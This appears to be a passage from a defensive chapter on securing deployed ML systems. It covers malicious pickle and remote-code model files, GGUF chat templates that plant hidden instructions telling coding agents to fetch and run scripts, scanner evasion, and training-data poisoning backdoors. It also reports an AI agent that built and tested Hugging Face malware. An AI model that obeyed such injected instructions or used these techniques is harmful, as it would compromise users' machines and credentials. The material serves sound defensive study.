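# Securing AI supply chains, model assets and technical debt in deployed machine-learning systems

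## What a deployed machine-learning system is built from

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes partly from examples rather than entirely from written rules. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights*, until the system's outputs fit the examples. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can run the model. A system counts as deployed once people depend on it in daily use. By then it also contains datasets, programs that load and run the model, settings, and the passwords and keys that connect it to other services. Any file that goes into the system is an *artefact*, whether it holds weights, configuration, data, a software package or a container image (a program bundled with everything it needs to run). Most artefacts come from outside the organisation that runs the system, and the software and people that produce and deliver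 them make up the system's supply chain.

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, divide the AI software supply chain into four layers. Software in the data layer collects and cleans text or images. The training layer turns the data into weights. The inference layer runs the trained model, combining its weights with instructions, documents and outside services to answer requests. These three layers rest on the fourth, a shared substrate of containers, monitoring tools and tools for building and releasing software.

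One estimate of the total size starts with 48 open-source projects that have documented production use, enough to fill every job in the four layers. These projects list 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Only 83 million of those lines belong to the 48 projects, so their dependencies contain nearly four times as much code as the projects themselves. No company runs exactly this stack, and one that only serves a downloaded model can do without much of the training software. But the count omits graphics-chip drivers and the indirect dependencies of the C and C++ projects.

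### A customer-service assistant, part by part

This section uses the example of an invented travel company whose assistant answers questions about bookings, searches the company's help pages, and can change or cancel a reservation. Airbnb runs a similar assistant, which it says resolved over 40% of customer issues without a human agent in early 2026 (CXM, *Airbnb Claims "Best AI Self-Solve in All of Travel"*). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Lung (2025), in *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app*, that the assistant draws on 13 models from OpenAI, Alibaba, Google and open-source providers. The invented company's assistant starts from a single model, which is enough to show the parts of a deployed system.

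**Training data.** The model is trained on text that another developer gathered, much of it from the web. Anyone who controls a page in the collection can change a little of that text, while the engineers who write the filters can change much more. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a data vendor may alter its cleaning procedure, or a web crawler its rule for dropping duplicates, without any version number changing downstream. The travel company sees none of these changes and trusts the developer to have known what went into the data.

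**Base model.** A base model is a general-purpose model that others adapt to their own work. Few organisations can afford to train one, so the travel company picks an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights but may keep the data and training method private. Many systems can be built on a single family of such models. Constellation Research cites a 2026 Hugging Face count of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

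A company that deploys another developer's base model takes on trust things it would struggle to establish itself. In April 2026 the US House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) wrote to Airbnb about its use of Qwen, asking for any assessment of where the training data came from, the results of any security evaluation of the weights before deployment, and any independent audit for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The letter is part of an investigation of Chinese models and does not show that Qwen contains a backdoor, but a careful buyer would want the same answers about a base model from anywhere. The committees later put similar questions to the delivery company DoorDash, and the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026)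 acknowledges that firms have practical reasons for choosing these models, including lower cost and more room to customise.

Companies that buy a ready-made assistant may not know which base model it uses. Intercom, whose customer-service agent handles over two million conversations a week, told VentureBeat in March 2026 that its new model is built on an open-weight model. It declined to name that model and said it planned to switch base models over time. Anysphere released its coding model Composer 2 before disclosing that it had built it on Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

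**Model hub.** The travel company downloads its base model from a model hub, a public site for sharing models and datasets. The largest, Hugging Face, lists over two million models and 1.5 million datasets. The account that uploaded a model can replace its files, and so can anyone who breaks into that account. Information about which model another was built from is also unreliable, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), because it depends on descriptions that users type in by hand and often leave empty or inconsistent. The file format can be a risk too, because loading a file saved in pickle, Python's general storage format, can run code.

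The files behind a model's name on the hub can change. Unless the company asks for a particular version, it gets whatever is currently on the "main" branch, as the Hugging Face forum thread *How to properly handle model versions* explains. Even a label such as "v1.0.0" can later point to different files. Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security mistakes, therefore has a rule, *B615*, that flags any download that does not name a specific commit, a frozen snapshot of the files. A commit's identifier is a *hash*, a short string that a program computes from some data and that changes if even one bit of the data changes. With modern hash functions, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A company that recorded the hash of the model it tested can check months later that it is loading the same one.

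**Fine-tuning.** The base model lacks information about the company's refund rules, so the company's engineers train it further on past support conversations. A common method, LoRA, keeps the base weights fixed and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* describes this practice at Airbnb, where a large adapter for a model with eight billion weights takes days to train, while a small one that corrects a single fault takes under an hour on one graphics chip. The company's staff control this step, but customers also influence it, because their conversations become the next round of training data. Badly processed data can cause faults in the model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, cite a developer's report of a model that began inserting unrequested web links after fine-tuning on such data.

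The adapter also works properly only with the exact base it was trained on. Cesarano and Monperrus note that no package manager records or enforces this pairing. If the company fetches a newer base under the old name, the adapter may still load, and the system's answers may change without warning.

**Packages and the release pipeline.** Engineers assemble the assistant's code from packages, ready-made pieces of software that they install from public registries. The maintainers of each package can change what it does in the next version, and the travel company trusts all of them, including those it has never heard of. Each package reaches the registry through a *release pipeline*, the automated steps that build, sign and publish a version of the software. The travel company has its own pipeline for the assistant. A pipeline needs *credentials*, which are passwords, keys or tokens that another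 program checks before it allows an action such as publishing a package or replacing the model in production.

The signing step produces a *digital signature*, a value that the publisher computes from a file with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved this exact file, but not that the holder was honest or that the key was still under the publisher's control. An attacker who controls the pipeline can make it sign a malicious version of the file.

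**Serving program.** An inference server loads the weights, listens for requests over the network and returns answers. The administrators who configure it can redirect traffic to a different model without altering any artefact. They can also quantise the model, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory, which changes its behaviour slightly but not its name. Before answering, the assistant draws passages from a searchable index of the company's help pages, so anyone who can edit a help page can change what customers hear without training the model. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes much of this serving software as young, fast-changing and often run outside hardened production environments. If the operators leave a server without a login, a stranger can use its expensive chips, copy the model or tamper with it.

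**Gateway and user.** Requests pass through a gateway, a program that puts several model providers behind one address. After launch, the travel company decides to send its hardest questions to a commercial model, so the gateway holds a key for that provider. It also has access to every customer's message. The provider can replace the model behind its service at any time. The company can restore its own earlier prompts and filters, but not a model the provider has withdrawn. The assistant also holds a credential for the booking system, which it needs to cancel bookings. The customer controls only the text of their messages, but the company may save that text for training.

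### Where the checks for ordinary software stop working

An engineer can find out what a script does by reading it. Cesarano and Monperrus call such files symbolic artefacts, because their contents specify what they do, and distinguish them from trained artefacts such as weights and adapters. Reading a model's eight billion weights does not show how the assistant will treat a refund request. The engineer has to run the model on test questions, and no test set covers everything customers will type. Training produces the weights from data, so changing the data changes the model's behaviour, and a review of the code will not reveal the change.

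Ordinary software can also be checked with a reproducible build, in which an outsider recompiles the published source code and compares hashes. A mismatch exposes tampering somewhere between source and product. Training has been hard to reproduce this way because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 again leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Graphics chips split long sums into thousands of pieces and combine them in an order that varies with the hardware and settings. The tiny differences build up during training, so two runs of the same recipe end with different weights.

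Work from September 2026 shows that training can be reproduced, although Cesarano and Monperrus concluded that this is inherently impossible. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek made the training of its large V4 model deterministic from end to end, so that the same computation gives the same bits each time. Determinism on a developer's own machines is still a weaker guarantee than a result that outsiders can confirm on theirs. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, achieved this stronger guarantee for a model of 1.6 billion weights by forcing every sum into one fixed order on all supported hardware, which makes computation somewhat slower. They published the data, the code and a saved copy of the model from every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the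 result bit for bit. One machine could not replay the whole run, so checking all of it requires many auditors who each replay some of the steps.

An audit of this kind proves that the declared data and recipe produced the weights. Outsiders can search the data, but the audit does not prove they were harmless. Approximate checks, which test only whether a repeated run produces a statistically similar result, are weaker still. Donaghy and colleagues object that such a check could miss a few poisoned examples, which can be enough to plant a backdoor. The travel company has none of these assurances for its base model, because an open-weight release leaves out at least part of what an auditor would need.

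That limits what it can learn from a matching hash. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries, warns that hashes and signatures only verify that data matches what the source published, so they don't detect changes made before publication. Identical weights also don't guarantee identical answers. The other requests a server is handling at the same time can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can alter the answer. Yang and colleagues cite measurements on one seven-billion-weight model in which batch size and hardware together changed accuracy by up to nine percentage points. A change in the assistant's answers therefore doesn't by itself show that somebody replaced the model.

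### Tampering, theft and neglect

Attackers can harm the assistant by tampering with its components before they reach the company. They plant text in the training data, replace a model on the hub or slip code into a package, and the company installs the result itself. In a theft, an intruder takes something the company holds, such as its adapter, its customers' conversations or the keys in its gateway. A hash check helps against some tampering but doesn't stop a thief from copying a file. One attack can involve both tampering and theft. Cesarano and Monperrus report that early in 2026 attackers got into the release pipeline of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway package, and published a version that stole cloud credentials from those who installed it.

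Neglect can weaken a system even without an attacker. A package may go without its security fixes, or an engineer may change the model that builds the help-page index and forget to rebuild the index. Engineers call the later work that such shortcuts create technical debt. Saberidokht reports that Airbnb's engineers had checked language detection, preprocessing, the model and the serving path separately, but the combined system still behaved in ways they didn't expect. Their examples of faults between components include a preprocessing step that cut off a field the model relied on. Neglect also makes attacks easier, since an outdated package may have a flaw that attackers already know about.

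Developers' reports suggest that most visible security problems are in software and tools. Nguyen and colleagues collected 312,868 security discussions from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, and sorted the problems in a sample of 753 posts by hand. They counted 945 instances in systems and software, 339 in external tools and services, 164 in models and 77 in data, so software and tools account for 84% of the total. The largest single group, with 325 instances, is incompatible files, frameworks and packages, which are often as much ordinary malfunctions as security problems. The low figures for models and data are less reliable, because developers can report only what they notice, and a backdoor in the weights shows no sign until someone uses the trigger.

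## How opening a model file can run an attacker's code

The travel company's engineers have to load the base model they downloaded before they can test it. Loading involves *deserialisation*, in which a program reads a stored file and rebuilds the objects it describes in memory. Besides the model's weights, the program needs information on how to arrange them into layers, split text into pieces and lay out a conversation. Some formats supply part of that information as code. If the code comes from an attacker, it runs with the same access as the person or server loading the model. On one of the travel company's servers, that could include access to cloud credentials and customers' conversations.

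### Why a pickle file can run code

Python's pickle format can store almost any object a Python program can create. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the object rather than a plain description of it. A small interpreter inside Python, the pickle machine, carries out the instructions one at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile in which each new item goes on top.

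Most of the instructions in the file create simple things such as numbers, text and lists, but some act on things outside it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into import, invoke and alter operations. An import operation fetches a named function or class from the computer's libraries, and an invoke operation calls it with arguments stored in the file. An alter operation changes an existing object, which may belong to the running program rather than to the model.

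Loading a harmless model requires these operations too. To rebuild one block of weights, the pickle machine imports a library function for making such blocks and puts the function on the stack. It adds the block's size and the location of its data, then calls the function and replaces these items with the result. When it reaches the stop instruction, it returns the top object on the stack to the program as the loaded model.

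An attacker can follow the same steps to call a function that runs operating-system commands, with a command of their choice as its argument. The pickle machine executes this like any other call, because the format doesn't limit which functions a model file can call. The command runs during loading, before anyone uses the model, and the rest of the file can still produce a working model. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011.

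Attackers commonly use this technique to open a reverse shell, which gives them remote control of the victim's computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository (the hub's term for a folder of model files) that was disguised as a language model but contained no weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle that opened a reverse shell. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days. The small size was a clue, since a real language model's weights usually take up gigabytes.

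Pickle is becoming less common among new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The real decline is probably smaller than the gap between these figures, because the earlier count included old repositories as well as new ones. Large developers still publish pickles, and the most popular file in the newer sample, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

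### What safetensors removes and what it leaves open

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file starts with a short header that lists each block of weights, its shape and its position in the file, followed by the weights themselves. The loader copies the weights into memory and never imports or calls anything that the file names, so the pickle attack doesn't work. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects any file that the declared blocks don't fill exactly. This prevents an attacker from appending a hidden program. Independent auditors have also reviewed the format.

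The travel company should therefore choose safetensors where it can, but the format protects only the weights file. The code that arranges the weights into a working model usually comes from an established library, but sometimes it comes from the same repository as the weights. The repository also supplies configuration files and a conversation template, which an attacker can use in ways described below.

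Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle beside it for users with older software. Repositories that offered both formats accounted for 1.7 billion downloads a month in early 2025, according to Kellas and colleagues. A program that loads the pickle from such a repository gets none of the protection safetensors provides. The format also places no limits on what the weights make the model do, so a backdoor in the weights survives conversion.

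### Code that comes with the model

Many engineers load language models with Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face that includes code for established model designs. A developer with a new design can put Python files in the model's repository and specify which of them the library should use in the configuration file, under `auto_map`. Transformers runs these files only if the user has set `trust_remote_code` to true. Loading the model then runs the publisher's code, even if the weights are in safetensors. Unless the user also names a specific commit, the permission extends to any code the publisher adds later.

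The security company JFrog found an attack of this kind on 24 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of the Llama model. The model's configuration file pointed to Python code that ran before the library read any weights. The code collected passwords and access keys from the server's environment and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firewall rule that allowed all traffic to Hugging Face would have let the stolen data out. The model's repository also contained two malicious pickles and a tampered chat template, but the default settings of current PyTorch and Transformers versions block both.

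JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent ran on ARTEX, which operators connect to a model of their choice, in this case GPT-5.4. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) describes ARTEX as an open-source system for automated penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system). Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the malware on its own machine, and this published the agent's API key and database password.

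Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model with no weights. Pickle scanners had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the malware had sent back data from a real victim. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes how an AI agent had already broken into Hugging Face's systems that July.

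Attackers can also persuade users to run a script themselves, which requires no special setting. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) reported a copy of an OpenAI release whose loading script installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) put the copy's downloads at about 244,000 within 18 hours, but noted suspicions that someone had inflated the number to make the repository look trustworthy. A high download count is therefore poor evidence of a model's safety or of how many people an attack reached.

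If a model needs its own code, ThreatRoundup advises engineers to read the Python files first and specify the exact commit they read. It also recommends allowing servers that load models to download from the hub but not upload to it. In the JFrog case, that restriction would have stopped the theft even after the code had run.

### Configuration files that name code

A configuration file in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, contains no code, but it can still cause code to run if the loading program takes a function's name from the file and calls that function. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) tested how well software guards against this. The researchers first reviewed the official documentation of five widely used machine-learning frameworks and five model hubs. They found two loading mechanisms that were described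 as secure and could restore a complete model from one file: safe mode, a setting in the Keras framework, and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. They then searched the source code of both by hand.

They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in each, and all of them let a model file run code chosen by the attacker. In Keras, a configuration file could list an ordinary Python function as a layer of the network, and Keras would call it while building the model. The maintainers then restricted imports to a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own, but the researchers used functions inside those modules to turn safe mode off. They also found that Keras ignored the safe mode setting for an older file format and didn't warn the user.

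Skops asks users to review and approve any unfamiliar object type before it loads a file. In two of the flaws, the check examined one part of an entry and the loader acted on another, so a user could approve something harmless and load something else. In the remaining flaw, a feature that writes model documentation switched to a pickle-based loader whenever a file was not in the expected format.

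The maintainers fixed all six flaws, but the fixes protect only people who install them, and Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases. During the discussions, Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary.

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how much a format can express, regardless of whether it stores data as JSON or pickle. ONNX, a format for exchanging models between frameworks, limits a model to a fixed set of mathematical operations. This makes an attack unlikely, but many scikit-learn models cannot be converted to ONNX. TensorFlow's SavedModel format can express far more, and TensorFlow's developers warn that loading an untrusted SavedModel is insecure. The study didn't examine safetensors or GGUF, so its results are not evidence that either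 is unsafe.

The researchers also surveyed practitioners about short loading scripts, without telling them the study concerned security. Among the 53 respondents who had loaded or shared models, average comfort with a Keras script rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on. The number who worried about the model running arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8. They recruited respondents through social media and personal contacts, so the figures may not hold for practitioners in general. But the size of the change suggests that many users take a reassuring name like "safe mode" as a guarantee of security.

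### Chat templates in GGUF files

GGUF is a file format for running language models on ordinary computers. Pillar Security says it is popular because quantised weights can make a model 50 to 75% smaller and because one file holds everything needed to run the model. That includes the *chat template*, a small program that converts a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The serving program runs it before every reply. Models in other formats also have chat templates, usually in a separate file.

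Common programs that load GGUF files run the template in a restricted environment where it cannot reach the operating system. Even there, the template controls what the model reads, so an attacker can use it to insert instructions that never appear in the chat window. The model may follow them as if they came from its operator. Pillar Security demonstrated this in July 2025 with test models.

Düzgün, of the Malspark project, found attackers using the technique in November 2026. A scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face turned up five malicious GGUF repositories with 2,428 downloads in total. Far fewer people may have been affected, since one person can download a model several times and not everyone who downloads a model runs it.

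Three of the repositories, with 482 of the downloads, came from one account and targeted coding agents. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction telling the agent to download and execute a script if it could run commands. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that nobody recovered the malware the script would have installed.

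A different account published the other two models, which together had 1,946 downloads. The attacker appended a Windows program to each file after the last block of weights. GGUF loaders never read that part of the file, so the models worked normally. The templates were clean when the models first appeared, on 22 and 24 November, but on 26 November the attacker replaced them with versions that made the model begin every answer with a command. Pasting the command into a terminal extracted and ran the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

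An engineer who reviewed either template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. Requesting that exact commit in later downloads would have kept the clean template, but the file would still have contained the dormant program. Loading the files did no harm by itself, because both attacks needed a further step from a user or an agent. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on any of the five. Düzgün's tool checks for suspicious templates and for data after the last block of weights. Users can also supply a template they have reviewed instead of using the one in the file.

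Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a copy of one still available from Ollama, another source of models, with 173 downloads. The copy's hash matched that of the malicious file. A takedown on one hub doesn't remove copies elsewhere, including those people have already downloaded.

### How scanners and restricted loaders work

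A scanner inspects a model file before anyone loads it. The simplest pickle scanners list the functions a file would import and compare them with a denylist of dangerous functions or an allowlist of permitted ones. A denylist misses any dangerous function that isn't on it, while an allowlist also flags harmless functions that were left off. Neither list works well for functions that have both legitimate and malicious uses, such as Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object. Many image-recognition models in the YOLO family need `getattr` to load, but attackers can use it too.

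DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues developed, analyses the loading steps themselves. It lets the real framework locate the pickle and then simulates the pickle machine. Whenever the file tries to import or call something that could be dangerous, DITTO records the attempt and continues with a placeholder instead of carrying it out. A language model then reads the relevant steps and judges whether they look like ordinary model-building. The researchers compared DITTO with three existing scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

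| Scanner | How it decides | Files it could scan | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Denylist and allowlist | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Simulated loading, judged by a language model | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only the files that each tool could scan, which makes the older scanners look better than they are. All three failed to analyse seven attack files that machine-learning frameworks would have loaded. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, therefore has a 0% miss rate in the table even though it couldn't examine every attack.

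DITTO's results also need caution because its developers assembled the test set. Its accuracy depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano as the judge, it missed 24 of the 92 attacks, whereas a Gemini model made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the judge. DITTO still caught the attack when the researchers tried this, but they describe the test as preliminary. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, while the others take a quarter of a second or less.

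Other work confirms that determined attackers can get past scanners. *ShadowPickle* (2026) presents attacks that evaded ten scanners and the checks on four model hubs. The Next Web (2026) describes an earlier case, found on Hugging Face by researchers at ReversingLabs, in which attackers had packed a malicious pickle in a way that broke the hub's scanner. Scans also take time. When the fake Qwen2 model was discovered after three days, some of the hub's scanners had reported no issue and the others still had it in their queues.

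Hugging Face combines several scanners and displays the most serious verdict. Digregorio and colleagues tested this system, with the hub's permission, by uploading working attacks for their six vulnerabilities several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled three "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never gave a final result for the other. Both "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. The hub also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" merely for containing a type of layer that can hold custom code. Of the 53 practitioners in the survey, 39 said that a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable loading a shared model.

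A restricted loader blocks calls to any function outside its allowlist as a model loads. It can therefore stop an attack that no scanner has recognised, if the attack needs a forbidden function. PyTorch has used such a loader by default since version 2.6, through the `weights_only` setting. The loader also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles and found that 15.4% contained at least one file the loader would reject. Some library maintainers respond by turning the protection off. The language-processing library flair does this in its own loading function, so users may lose the protection without choosing to.

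PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, tries to reduce this problem by creating an allowlist for each machine-learning library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions its models need. In tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. PyTorch's loader accepted 22% fewer harmless models. An attacker could still try to combine permitted functions into something harmful, as Digregorio and colleagues did with Keras. If the travel company has to load a pickle that a restricted loader rejects, it can load the file on an isolated machine that holds no credentials and convert the weights to safetensors there.

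### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious files are very rare. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that five of the 226,310 GGUF repositories covered by the November scan of Hugging Face were malicious. Suppose a scanner catches all five and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It would raise about 226 false alarms (0.001 × 226,305), so only five of about 231 alarms, or roughly 2%, would be correct.

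The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1% is low for a pickle scanner. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, there would be nearly 1,600 false alarms, and only 0.3% of all alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless repository in 45,000. The result also depends on how many malicious repositories exist, and the November scan may have missed some. If there were 50 instead of five, and a scanner caught them all with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 18% of its alarms would be correct.

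Hugging Face's pickle scans also flag files that appear harmless. Qin and colleagues collected the hub's scan results for 8,859 pickle files from popular repositories. The scans had labeled 21 of them "unsafe", but the researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious.

How to respond to an alarm depends on who receives it. A hub that disabled every flagged repository in the GGUF example would take down 226 harmless ones along with five harmful ones. The travel company might load 20 models in a year, so at the same false-alarm rate it has only about a 2% chance of seeing any false alarm. It can choose another model or have an engineer investigate the warning. Investigating is easier if the scanner shows how the file uses the suspicious function. PickleScan reports little more than the function's name, whereas DITTO reduced the 258 recorded steps of one malicious file to the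 two an engineer needed to read.

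## Poisoned training data and hidden behaviour in weights

A backdoored model can come in a safetensors file that contains no code and matches the publisher's hash. Microsoft (2026) compares such a backdoor to a conditional instruction the model has learned, which makes it do what the attacker chose when a certain trigger appears. The file stores this instruction only as numbers among billions of similar numbers, so file scanners have nothing to find. A signature covers the file's bytes, not the model's behaviour, so a developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data will put a genuine signature on a backdoored model.

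*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the idea its standard form. It considered people who pay someone else to train a model, or who download a trained one and adapt it. Its examples were networks that recognised handwritten digits and US street signs. A backdoored network did as well on the user's test images as the best networks without a backdoor, but gave wrong answers on images the attacker had chosen. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with an earlier hidden Trojan in a neural network, in 2013.

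### Three ways into the travel company's model

An attacker can post poisoned text on web pages and wait for the base model's developer to collect it. An attacker can also poison the data used for fine-tuning. In a dataset of support conversations, a contractor who writes or edits the replies can pair a trigger with a bad answer more easily than a customer, who writes only the other side. Someone can also take a clean base model, train a backdoor into it or change selected weights directly, and upload the result under a plausible name. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studied direct weight changes in models from 14 architecture families.

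Poisoned data works through ordinary training. A few examples pair a trigger with the attacker's chosen behaviour, and training adjusts the weights to reproduce that pairing. If the trigger is rare, almost no clean examples contain it, so they do little to weaken the association.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest model read over 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100,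 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for 72 models in total.

The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Anthropic explains that each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They chose gibberish because they could measure it right after the main training, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

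The researchers tested each model on 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* of its output, a measure that rises as text becomes harder to predict. Text was visibly worse when perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training, while output without the trigger stayed normal. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably on any model.

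Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in two smaller tests. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. The other, added during fine-tuning, made a model obey harmful requests it would normally refuse. In the fine-tuning test, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

### Why a fixed number matters more than a percentage

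In the main experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack both the smallest model, normally trained on 12 billion tokens, and the largest, normally trained on 260 billion. These documents made up 0.0035% of the smaller corpus and 0.00016% of the larger. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, which would take about 7,100 documents for the smaller corpus and 155,000 for the larger at the experiment's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

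Because the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a percentage of the training data, a developer can't stop it by adding more clean text. A larger crawl also takes in more pages where an attacker could have planted something. One likely reason the number stays fixed is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Anthropic adds that attackers' main difficulty was always getting text into the training data, so the finding may help defenders more than attackers.

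General damage to a model, by contrast, depends on the share of training data that is corrupted, so adding clean text reduces the harm. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training data and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. They found that Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

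The October 2025 result has limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little damage, and 13 billion weights is modest by current standards. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### What the 2026 follow-ups found

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later stages of training. They built agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They poisoned only the first stage, which used 100 billion tokens of web text, and then trained the models on clean example conversations, clean preference data and practice tasks.

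With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. The rate on a single try is lower. The trigger was a type of file path that could appear in a user's normal work, so the attacker wouldn't need to plant it. With a rare string as the trigger, the 32-try rate was 10.5%. With the file-path trigger, the 32-try rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Standard capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After the first stage, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

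The 250-document result doesn't carry over easily to this behaviour. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 short documents, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests, versus 20% in a comparable run at the full dose. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that had been enough to make models produce gibberish. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, so it is only a rough guide.

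Another open question was how much planted text would reach a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied web comments and found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a public web crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Automated posting could reach that many pages, but the researchers didn't test it on real sites, which may block bots. Their planted texts also averaged under 40 words, far less than the documents in the October 2025 experiment, so 250 comments might not be enough.

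Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one brand over another. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the poison shifted preferences by 19 percentage points, but clean fine-tuning reduced the shift to 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the effect, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The results may differ because a brand preference affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes, while the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted stays inactive unless its trigger appears.

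### Parts that look harmless on their own

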